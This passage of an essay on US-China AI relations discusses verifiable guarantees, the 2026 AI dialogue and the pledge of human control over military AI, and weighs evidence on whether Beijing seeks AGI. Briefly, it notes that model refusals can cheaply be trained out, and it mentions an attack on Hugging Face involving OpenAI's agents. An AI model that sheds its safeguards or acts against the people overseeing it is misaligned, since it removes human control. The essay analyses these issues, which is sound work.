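A state could also make the hostile act impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Sinking the *Washington* did this for one ship. For AI, a government could guarantee that its systems lack dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design radically new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities against another country, even if their own government ordered it. One step toward the second guarantee would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that developers train their models to follow.

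The technical obstacles are severe. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can train the refusals out of it for little money. Refusing to attack would also not be enough if the model could still help build a successor without that restriction, or invent a material that engineers later used in a weapon. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also rule out much useful science.

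A rival would have to verify both that the models it knows about are safe and that no others exist. Watching a government delete a model can't establish the second claim, because other copies could remain, whereas a foreign observer who watched a battleship sink in 1924 could have known that there was no copy of it.

Patell and Guest consider narrower guarantees on weapons more practical. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace only has to detect its location, whereas one built never to strike first has to determine who started the war. But each side would have reason to learn how to deceive such a weapon, and the guarantee would matter only if it covered much of the arsenal.

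### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

The rival described so far expects the state to gain a decisive lead. Patell and Guest argue that real rivals would be less certain. They might doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. If so, restraint is easier to demonstrate, because the state only has to reduce the rival's fear below the level at which the rival would attack.

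Let *k* be the probability that the United States gets a decisive lead, and *a* the probability that it would use the lead to destroy its rival's independence. The rival's condition for waiting in Patell and Guest's game then becomes:

*k* × *a* ≤ *c*/*V*

With the cost of attacking, *c*, again at 10 and the loss from domination, *V*, at 50, a rival that is certain of the lead (*k* = 1) waits only if it puts *a* at 0.2 or less. A rival that puts *k* at 0.4 waits if *a* is 0.5 or less. Modest signals that lowered *a* from 0.6 to 0.45 would therefore persuade the second rival not to attack, but not the first.

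This makes some fairly ordinary measures worth considering. Patell and Guest propose appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and no longer withholding details of the most secret weapons programs from most members of the responsible committees. They acknowledge that new rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons are coming. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, these reassurances need to last only until then.

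As the program succeeds, the rival becomes more certain and harder to reassure. When *k* rises to 0.9, the limit on *a* falls to about 0.22, and signals that were good enough a year earlier no longer are, although nobody's aims have changed. Leaders can also raise *k* and *V* by what they say. The day after meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his name for AI (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Chinese officials who believed him would need much stronger reassurance than officials who doubted that anyone could win in that sense.

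### What Washington and Beijing announced

The two governments' talks on AI grew out of their trade negotiations. According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, set up a dialogue on AI and held its first session during consultations from September 20 to 23. They planned another session before the end of November. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, either side could suspend it over a tariff dispute, and that suspension would not show what it intends to do about AI.

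Both governments published results when Xi's state visit to Washington ended. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Apart from the choice between "AI" and "super intelligence", the only real difference is that the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing "in" November.

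The two sides' other remarks were further apart. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. At the White House, Xi called instead for keeping AI development under human control. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes global regulation of that kind.

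On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he went further ten days later, after the two leaders had met in Shenzhen, saying that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The same week, the United States tightened its chip rules against China.

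Beijing's public account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as saying that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Those words could apply equally to weapons and to civilian systems that escape their developers' control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

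At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi both endorsed "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship.

A week later, on November 28, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work in practice. In the meantime, China had issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international rules on military AI and a UN role in making them, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي*. That statement ties China's hands slightly more than Bessent's announcement does, because Beijing put its own name to it. But China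 supported making rules without accepting any particular one.

### Which parts anyone can check

Outsiders can easily check whether the dialogue takes place, because meetings have dates and delegations, and both governments set a deadline at the end of November. But sending officials to a meeting takes little effort, so a government with hostile aims would attend as readily as any other.

The incident channel is partly verifiable because each government will know whether the other answers. An answer isn't guaranteed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The channel also commits each government a little to disclosure, since one that hid a serious incident would face consequences if the other found out. However, Berkowitz points out that it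 is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report. A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report it, and in the attack on Hugging Face that depended on OpenAI recognizing its own agents.

The United States and the Soviet Union made more exact promises in their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They agreed, among other things, that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Captains on both sides could see whether the other ship complied. The closest equivalent in the AI talks would be the exchange of testing methods, if it happens. Each side could run the other's tests on an open-weight model to see whether they work as described. It would learn how well its rival can test, but not whether the rival applies those tests to its secret models.

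Human involvement in military decisions is the hardest element to check. Bessent's statement contains two standards. The first covers "any" military decision and, taken literally, would forbid the automatic guns both navies already use to protect their ships from missiles. The second covers "major" actions and is more realistic, but neither government has said what counts as major or what a human has to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer might study a plan for an hour, or press a button because the software recommended it, and a foreign government could not tell the difference from satellite images. Operators could also switch from human approval to automatic fire by changing the software.

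The promise also requires little of the United States. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In September 2026, as Frudd notes, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. He could set it up without breaking the agreement as long as people approved its major operations.

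Perfect compliance with the promise would still reveal little about either country's aims. A government that wanted to dominate its rival would probably want its own officers in charge of the attack. If such a government would make this promise with probability 0.90 and a peaceful one with probability 0.95, hearing it lowers an observer's estimate of the probability that the rival seeks dominance from 0.30 to about 0.29. The promise could still prevent a war that neither side wanted by making a machine less likely to start one by mistake. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they publish a joint text there listing the decisions reserved for humans, each side will at least know what the other has promised.

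## A test case in whether China is seeking AGI

How much reassurance Washington needs from Beijing depends partly on what it thinks Beijing wants from AI. American specialists on China disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI at all, even though they read the same speeches, plans and company announcements.

### The two positions

Johnson (2025), in the Jamestown Foundation brief *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top priority for the Communist Party's technology planners. In Johnson's account, Beijing has two aims that support each other. It seeks breakthroughs in general models that would give China an AGI under its own control, and it seeks to spread AI through the economy, which would bring growth and political legitimacy in the meantime. Johnson therefore rejects the common view that Chinese policy puts applications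 first.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, however, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and instead want to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and public services (Chan, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) makes the same case in much the same words, so it adds little independent support. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the idea of a two-sided race powerful but misleading. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

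In the spring of 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an anonymous essay written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether China's leaders, developers and investors expect AI to surpass people at essentially all cognitive work within years, not decades. The Believer's best argument is that DeepSeek's success changed the outlook, leading to meetings between the company's founder and China's leaders and drawing new money into AI. The Skeptic replies that the money is spread widely and that official guidance is nearly all about applications. The author thinks the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warns that the evidence could change quickly.

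Johnson and Chan disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A government might rush to build AGI (a sprint), want it eventually without hurrying (patient pursuit), or want only useful AI (diffusion). Johnson's claim that AGI is a top priority suggests a sprint, but Johnson's account of two supporting aims fits patient pursuit better. Chan clearly rejects the idea that China is sprinting and, taken literally, also rejects patient pursuit. Evidence that China is putting AI into factories does not show that it wants only diffusion, because a government patiently pursuing AGI would do that too.

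### Xi's two speeches

Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. CSET notes that the Politburo holds such sessions about every six weeks, so it must have held more than 50 on other subjects in between. That is only weak evidence for the Skeptic's view that AI is one priority among many, because the leadership uses the sessions to work through a wide range of issues.

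In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI research and called the technology a strategic lever in global competition. Johnson thinks this presupposed ambitions for AGI, while acknowledging that Xi did not use the term. But a leader who wanted better factories and less dependence on foreign technology would also ask scientists for original breakthroughs, so the speech is about equally likely under all three readings.

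The wording of the 2025 speech matters more, and translators differ on it. Xi said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*. Johnson translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", CSET as "seize this critical moment and win superiority", and the newsletter Sinocism as "seize the initiative and gain the advantage". The first two suggest a contest that one side could win for good. The third is closer to the Chinese. *Xianji* is an early opening, like the one a company gets by entering a market before its competitors, and *youshi* is an everyday word for an advantage.

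The official headline of the same session was an instruction to emphasize application, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) translates as "prioritize practical application". Johnson quotes the words about gaining an advantage but not the headline. Someone arguing the other side could just as easily quote the headline and leave out those words. This is the selective attention that Yarhi-Milo found among leaders and intelligence services.

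Both sides also rely on very little material. According to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, the fullest public account is a Xinhua report. ChinaTalk counts it among Xi's very few direct statements on AI. Still, a government racing to build AGI would probably not have chosen a headline about applying AI unless it wanted to mislead foreigners.

### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China published its plan for 2026–2030. One clause encourages developers to explore paths toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But Johnson had already found the same term in the government's 2017 AI plan, in a passage about mathematical models, so whether the 2026 plan was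 the first depends on how one translates the 2017 plan.

Specialists writing for DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) disagree about what the new clause means. Paul Triolo takes it to mean AGI. Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and points out that it stresses range of use rather than the humanlike intelligence usually stressed in American definitions of AGI.

The Chinese text of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) gives both Costigan and Triolo some support. The next sentence calls for *tongyong* large models to develop alongside models for particular industries, and there *tongyong* plainly means "general-purpose", as Costigan translates it. But Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, and planners would have little reason to ask for paths toward something China already has, which favors Triolo's reading. The plan also includes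 a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its frontier research projects, but lists it under brain science rather than AI.

The plan's verbs are better evidence of its priorities than its mention of AGI. It uses *tansuo*, "explore", for AGI, but *qiangzhan*, to seize before others can, for the commanding heights of AI's industrial use. It reserves "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies. In Euclera's English translation, the plan provides only for "feasibility studies" of ultra-large computing clusters. A box on infrastructure sets a target of 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G networks but no target for computing power.

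This is a fair test of Johnson's argument. In October 2025, Johnson expected Beijing to soon set more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability. Five months later, the plan's sections on computing and models contained no such figures. The government's annual work report, published at the same time, did not mention AGI, as Costigan notes. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as frontier research and that the new one is organized around deployment. If AGI had been moving toward the center of Chinese strategy, the emphasis should have shifted toward frontier research instead.

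Some readers are confident that the clause means AGI but are still unimpressed by it. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and concludes that the drafters probably did not understand what AGI would mean. They may equally have understood this and doubted that AGI was near.

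The history of the phrase gives Johnson a better argument. In May 2023 the city of Beijing called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and national planners used almost the same words three years later. The city had also helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, with support from central ministries. An idea that began in local programs may therefore have been moving up through the government.

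But local officials used the term loosely. Anhui province held an AGI competition that drew more than 300 teams. Winners could get subsidies if they brought their projects to the province, so a company that made hospital software would have had good reason to call it AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an industry ministry funding round that grouped AGI with the metaverse and planned data centers with just 1,024 AI chips. Counting official programs with AGI in their names will overstate how much China is doing to build it.

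### Could the real program be secret?

The Believer explains this modest wording by saying that Beijing does not want to alarm Washington. That is possible, but Chinese officials use five-year plans to set budgets and priorities, so wording that hid a national AGI campaign from American readers would also hide it from the provincial officials who had to carry it out. Modest wording could still hide a small program run by the central government or the armed forces, which would not need provincial officials to carry it out.

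China has run such a program before. Its leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, and the following year a national science plan listed the peaceful use of atomic energy among its main tasks. By August 1964, American analysts had concluded from satellite photographs that a site at Lop Nur, in western China, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. They still thought China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, because they doubted it had enough material for one. They did not know how far China had progressed in enriching uranium. China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

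The analysts got the date wrong, but they had no doubt about what China was trying to build. A tall tower surrounded by measuring instruments in an empty desert had no civilian purpose. A secret AGI program could run in an ordinary data center and would have no equivalent of the tower.

### Founders and a famous recruit

Several Chinese executives say openly that they want AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI as calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that because wages account for about half of the world's economic output, an AI that could do more than 80 percent of what people do would create the largest industry in the world. By September 2025 Wu was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

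Johnson treats Wu's remark as a sign of what the party-state now believes. That assumes the government decides what Alibaba's chief executive says about the future of AI. Wu was also raising the company's AI spending and had to justify it to shareholders. Other executives disagree with him. Robin Li of Baidu, for example, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. If executives were repeating a Party line on AGI, Li would be unlikely to contradict it.

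Liang's meetings with Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 are better evidence, because they involve the government directly. The Skeptic looks at Li's next work report, which promised wide application of large models and support for AI phones and computers. If Liang asked for help building AGI, the report showed no sign that he got it. But outsiders do not know what he asked for, and the leaders may have invited him mainly to show that they supported private business again.

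A government may also help to build AGI without having decided to. In the DigiChina forum on the plan, Ben Murphy notes that the plan gives companies a larger part in national decisions about technology and lets leading ones choose their own technical routes on state projects. Another contributor, Charles Sun, argues that Beijing does not tell companies which models to build but uses procurement and cheap electricity to make it profitable for them to follow its priorities. A developer that wanted AGI could accept those incentives, sell useful products and spend the proceeds on AGI research.

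In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, named Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. The appointment shows that Tencent wanted stronger models and could attract a leading researcher away from an American company. But Tencent would want stronger models even if it cared only about games, advertising and WeChat, and its government had no interest in AGI. The hire is useful evidence about what Tencent may soon be able to do, but it is equally likely under all three readings, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

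### Spending and an import limit

Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the combined $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Alibaba would spend about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the American companies' average of about $163 billion each. State-backed finance does not close the gap. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support over five years, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the money also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing.

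Such totals may show only that China lacks the chips and money to pursue AGI at the American pace, not that it has chosen to stay out of the race. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and their investors have less money than American ones. The Brookings commentary itself attributes China's approach partly to necessity. If that is right, Beijing may favor diffusion because it expects to lose a contest over compute, and it could change course if Chinese factories began to produce enough good chips.

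How China uses its chips is more informative than how much it spends. According to the Skeptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went into many smaller data centers, a good number of which stood partly idle. A government in a hurry to build AGI could have tried to bring the chips together. Local governments and companies would have resisted, however, so the failure to do this does not prove that the government didn't want to.

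The most revealing evidence is the Brookings commentary's report that China limited imports of the H200, to protect its own chipmakers, after the United States relaxed its controls and allowed sales of the chip. A government that expected AGI within a few years and was determined to get there first would probably have bought every H200 it could. But if it expected the contest to last decades, it might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers later.

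In Jervis's terms, this decision is closer to an index than to a signal, and it is more credible because Beijing was not trying to reassure anyone with it. It fits the plan's "extraordinary measures" for chips and Chan's description of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors. China does seem to have a crash program, but its aim is to secure a supply of chips, which would serve patient pursuit and diffusion equally well.

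An observer who looks only at chips could miss some kinds of AGI research. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing institute, has long argued that ever larger language models will not produce general intelligence. Milliyet's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026) reports that an official of China's industry ministry promised to prepare for brain-inspired AI and for world models, systems that learn how their surroundings behave. If such methods need less compute, China could pursue them without building a giant cluster. The same official measured progress by adoption, saying that more than 30 percent of large manufacturers now use AI. But an industry ministry would track adoption whether or not China's leaders wanted AGI, so the figure is little help in judging their intentions.

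### Putting numbers on the three readings

The table gives rough estimates of how probable each piece of evidence would be under each reading. The figures are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Sprint | Patient pursuit | Diffusion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's 2018 speech | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| April 2025 session with a headline about application | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
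| Half a sentence on AGI in the Five-Year Plan | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| AGI ambitions at DeepSeek and Alibaba | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Tencent's recruitment of Yao | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Much lower spending than American companies | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Limits on H200 imports | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the three readings start out equally likely and every row is treated as independent, the probabilities come to about 1 percent for a sprint, 56 percent for patient pursuit and 43 percent for diffusion only. The 1 percent is too low because the rows are not independent. The same officials shape the speeches and the plan, and the chip shortage affects both spending and import policy. Using only the more informative row from each of those two pairs raises the probability of a sprint to about 5 percent. Allowing for a secret program would raise it further, since its managers would want the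 public documents to look as they do.

The figures for patient pursuit and diffusion stay close however the rows are combined, and no single item is much more likely under one than the other. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that Beijing is rushing toward AGI, but it does little to settle whether Beijing wants AGI at all.

Johnson's argument is hard to refute for the same reason. If spreading AI and building AGI support each other, every adoption program fits the theory. Chan's statement that AGI is not the goal also goes further than the evidence, because a government can have a long-term aim it rarely mentions. Johnson and Chan could probably agree that Beijing would like Chinese companies to build AGI one day but is unwilling to give up much else for it now.

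### American aims as they look from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who studied American documents in the same way would find more alarming language. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed as its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg justified the idea by telling Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. He later became a senior State Department official in the Trump administration.

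However, the commission cannot spend money or give orders, and people usually call for a program because it does not exist. A year later, Congress set up a committee to study AGI, which is much less than a Manhattan Project. But by then Trump had issued an order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. In it, he compared the program's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A Chinese analyst who knew of the commission's advice could easily take the order as a sign that Washington had followed that advice.

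The White House's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race" (July 2025), presents the same difficulty. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, quotes its aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of its measures concern deregulation, data centers, exports and the adoption of AI, and it does not set a goal of building AGI. Chorzempa finds striking similarities with the Chinese plan, in which officials write of storming fortified positions and winning the strategic initiative. Chinese analysts who read the American plan as Johnson reads Chinese ones would focus on the language about dominance, while those who read it as Chan does would notice all the measures for adoption.

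Trump's claim in November 2026 that the United States leads in superintelligence could mislead Chinese readers. His administration uses the word broadly, so he may have meant only that American AI is ahead, but a Chinese translator who chose the technical term would make the claim sound much larger. American readers could likewise read too much into *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

China's leaders rarely explain in public what they think Washington wants. Three days after the Action Plan appeared, Li Qiang warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He did not name the United States, and he was also seeking support from developing countries for a new international AI organization. Chinese writers outside the leadership, including the military researchers who took AlphaGo as a sign of American power, have been more direct.

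These Chinese readers have public evidence that their American counterparts lack. American companies say they are building AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the compute they think it requires. In January 2025 Trump announced the Stargate data center project at the White House beside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, both of whom talked about AGI. Liang's meetings with Xi and Li produced no comparable announcement. A Chinese analyst can therefore be fairly sure that leading American companies are trying to build AGI as fast as they can, and that the president is happy to be seen with them. But whether the American government has its own plan for AGI is about as uncertain as whether the Chinese government does.

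The two readings also reinforce each other. Helberg pointed to a Chinese race to AGI to justify an American program. Chinese officials who want more money for AI can now cite his commission's recommendation.

### The five conditions, and what would change minds

It is hard to tell whether China is seeking AGI mostly because AGI, unlike a disputed territory, is not an identifiable object. In 1964 nobody needed to settle what would count as a Chinese atomic bomb. With AGI, Johnson's evidence includes general-purpose models, software agents and brain-inspired research, while ChinaTalk's debaters mean AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Some of the dispute would disappear if both sides used one definition.

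Few of China's actions are specific to AGI, and even its limit on H200 imports is evidence only about whether it is in a hurry. Beijing set that limit, so the decision reveals something about Beijing, but Beijing doesn't choose Alibaba's slogans or Tencent's scientists. Neither government has given up anything important to show that it isn't seeking AGI.

The condition that holds best in China's case is that a rival's aims last long enough for others to read them. AI Safety in China finds that the Five-Year Plan repeats some of the August 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy almost word for word, and the annual work reports have promoted the same policy since 2024. Washington reversed its rules on selling chips to China several times in the same period. An American analyst who read Chinese policy correctly in 2024 would still have been roughly right in 2026. The plan runs to 2030,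 although Beijing could depart from it sooner if its leaders came to believe that AGI was near.

Several developments should move a follower of Chan toward Johnson's view. The government might approve one of the ultra-large clusters it is now studying and reserve it for a single developer or laboratory. It might give AGI a budget or a deadline, or start buying every advanced American chip on offer. It might also stop leading developers from publishing their models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) celebrates the open release of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 as a contribution to the world, so an order to keep its successors secret would be a marked change. None of these steps would be conclusive alone. Large clusters also serve ordinary customers, and a ban on publication might be a precaution against hackers.

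A follower of Johnson should become more doubtful if Chinese chip production rises sharply and the new chips go to hospitals, factories and phone companies instead of a few large training projects. A shortage of compute would then no longer explain Beijing's restraint, which would look more like a choice. The premier's next work report, due in March 2027, is a smaller test. Another year without a mention of AGI would fit a strategy of diffusion slightly better than the patient pursuit of AGI. A mention of *tongyong rengong zhineng* would be hard to interpret until analysts agreed on how to translate the term.
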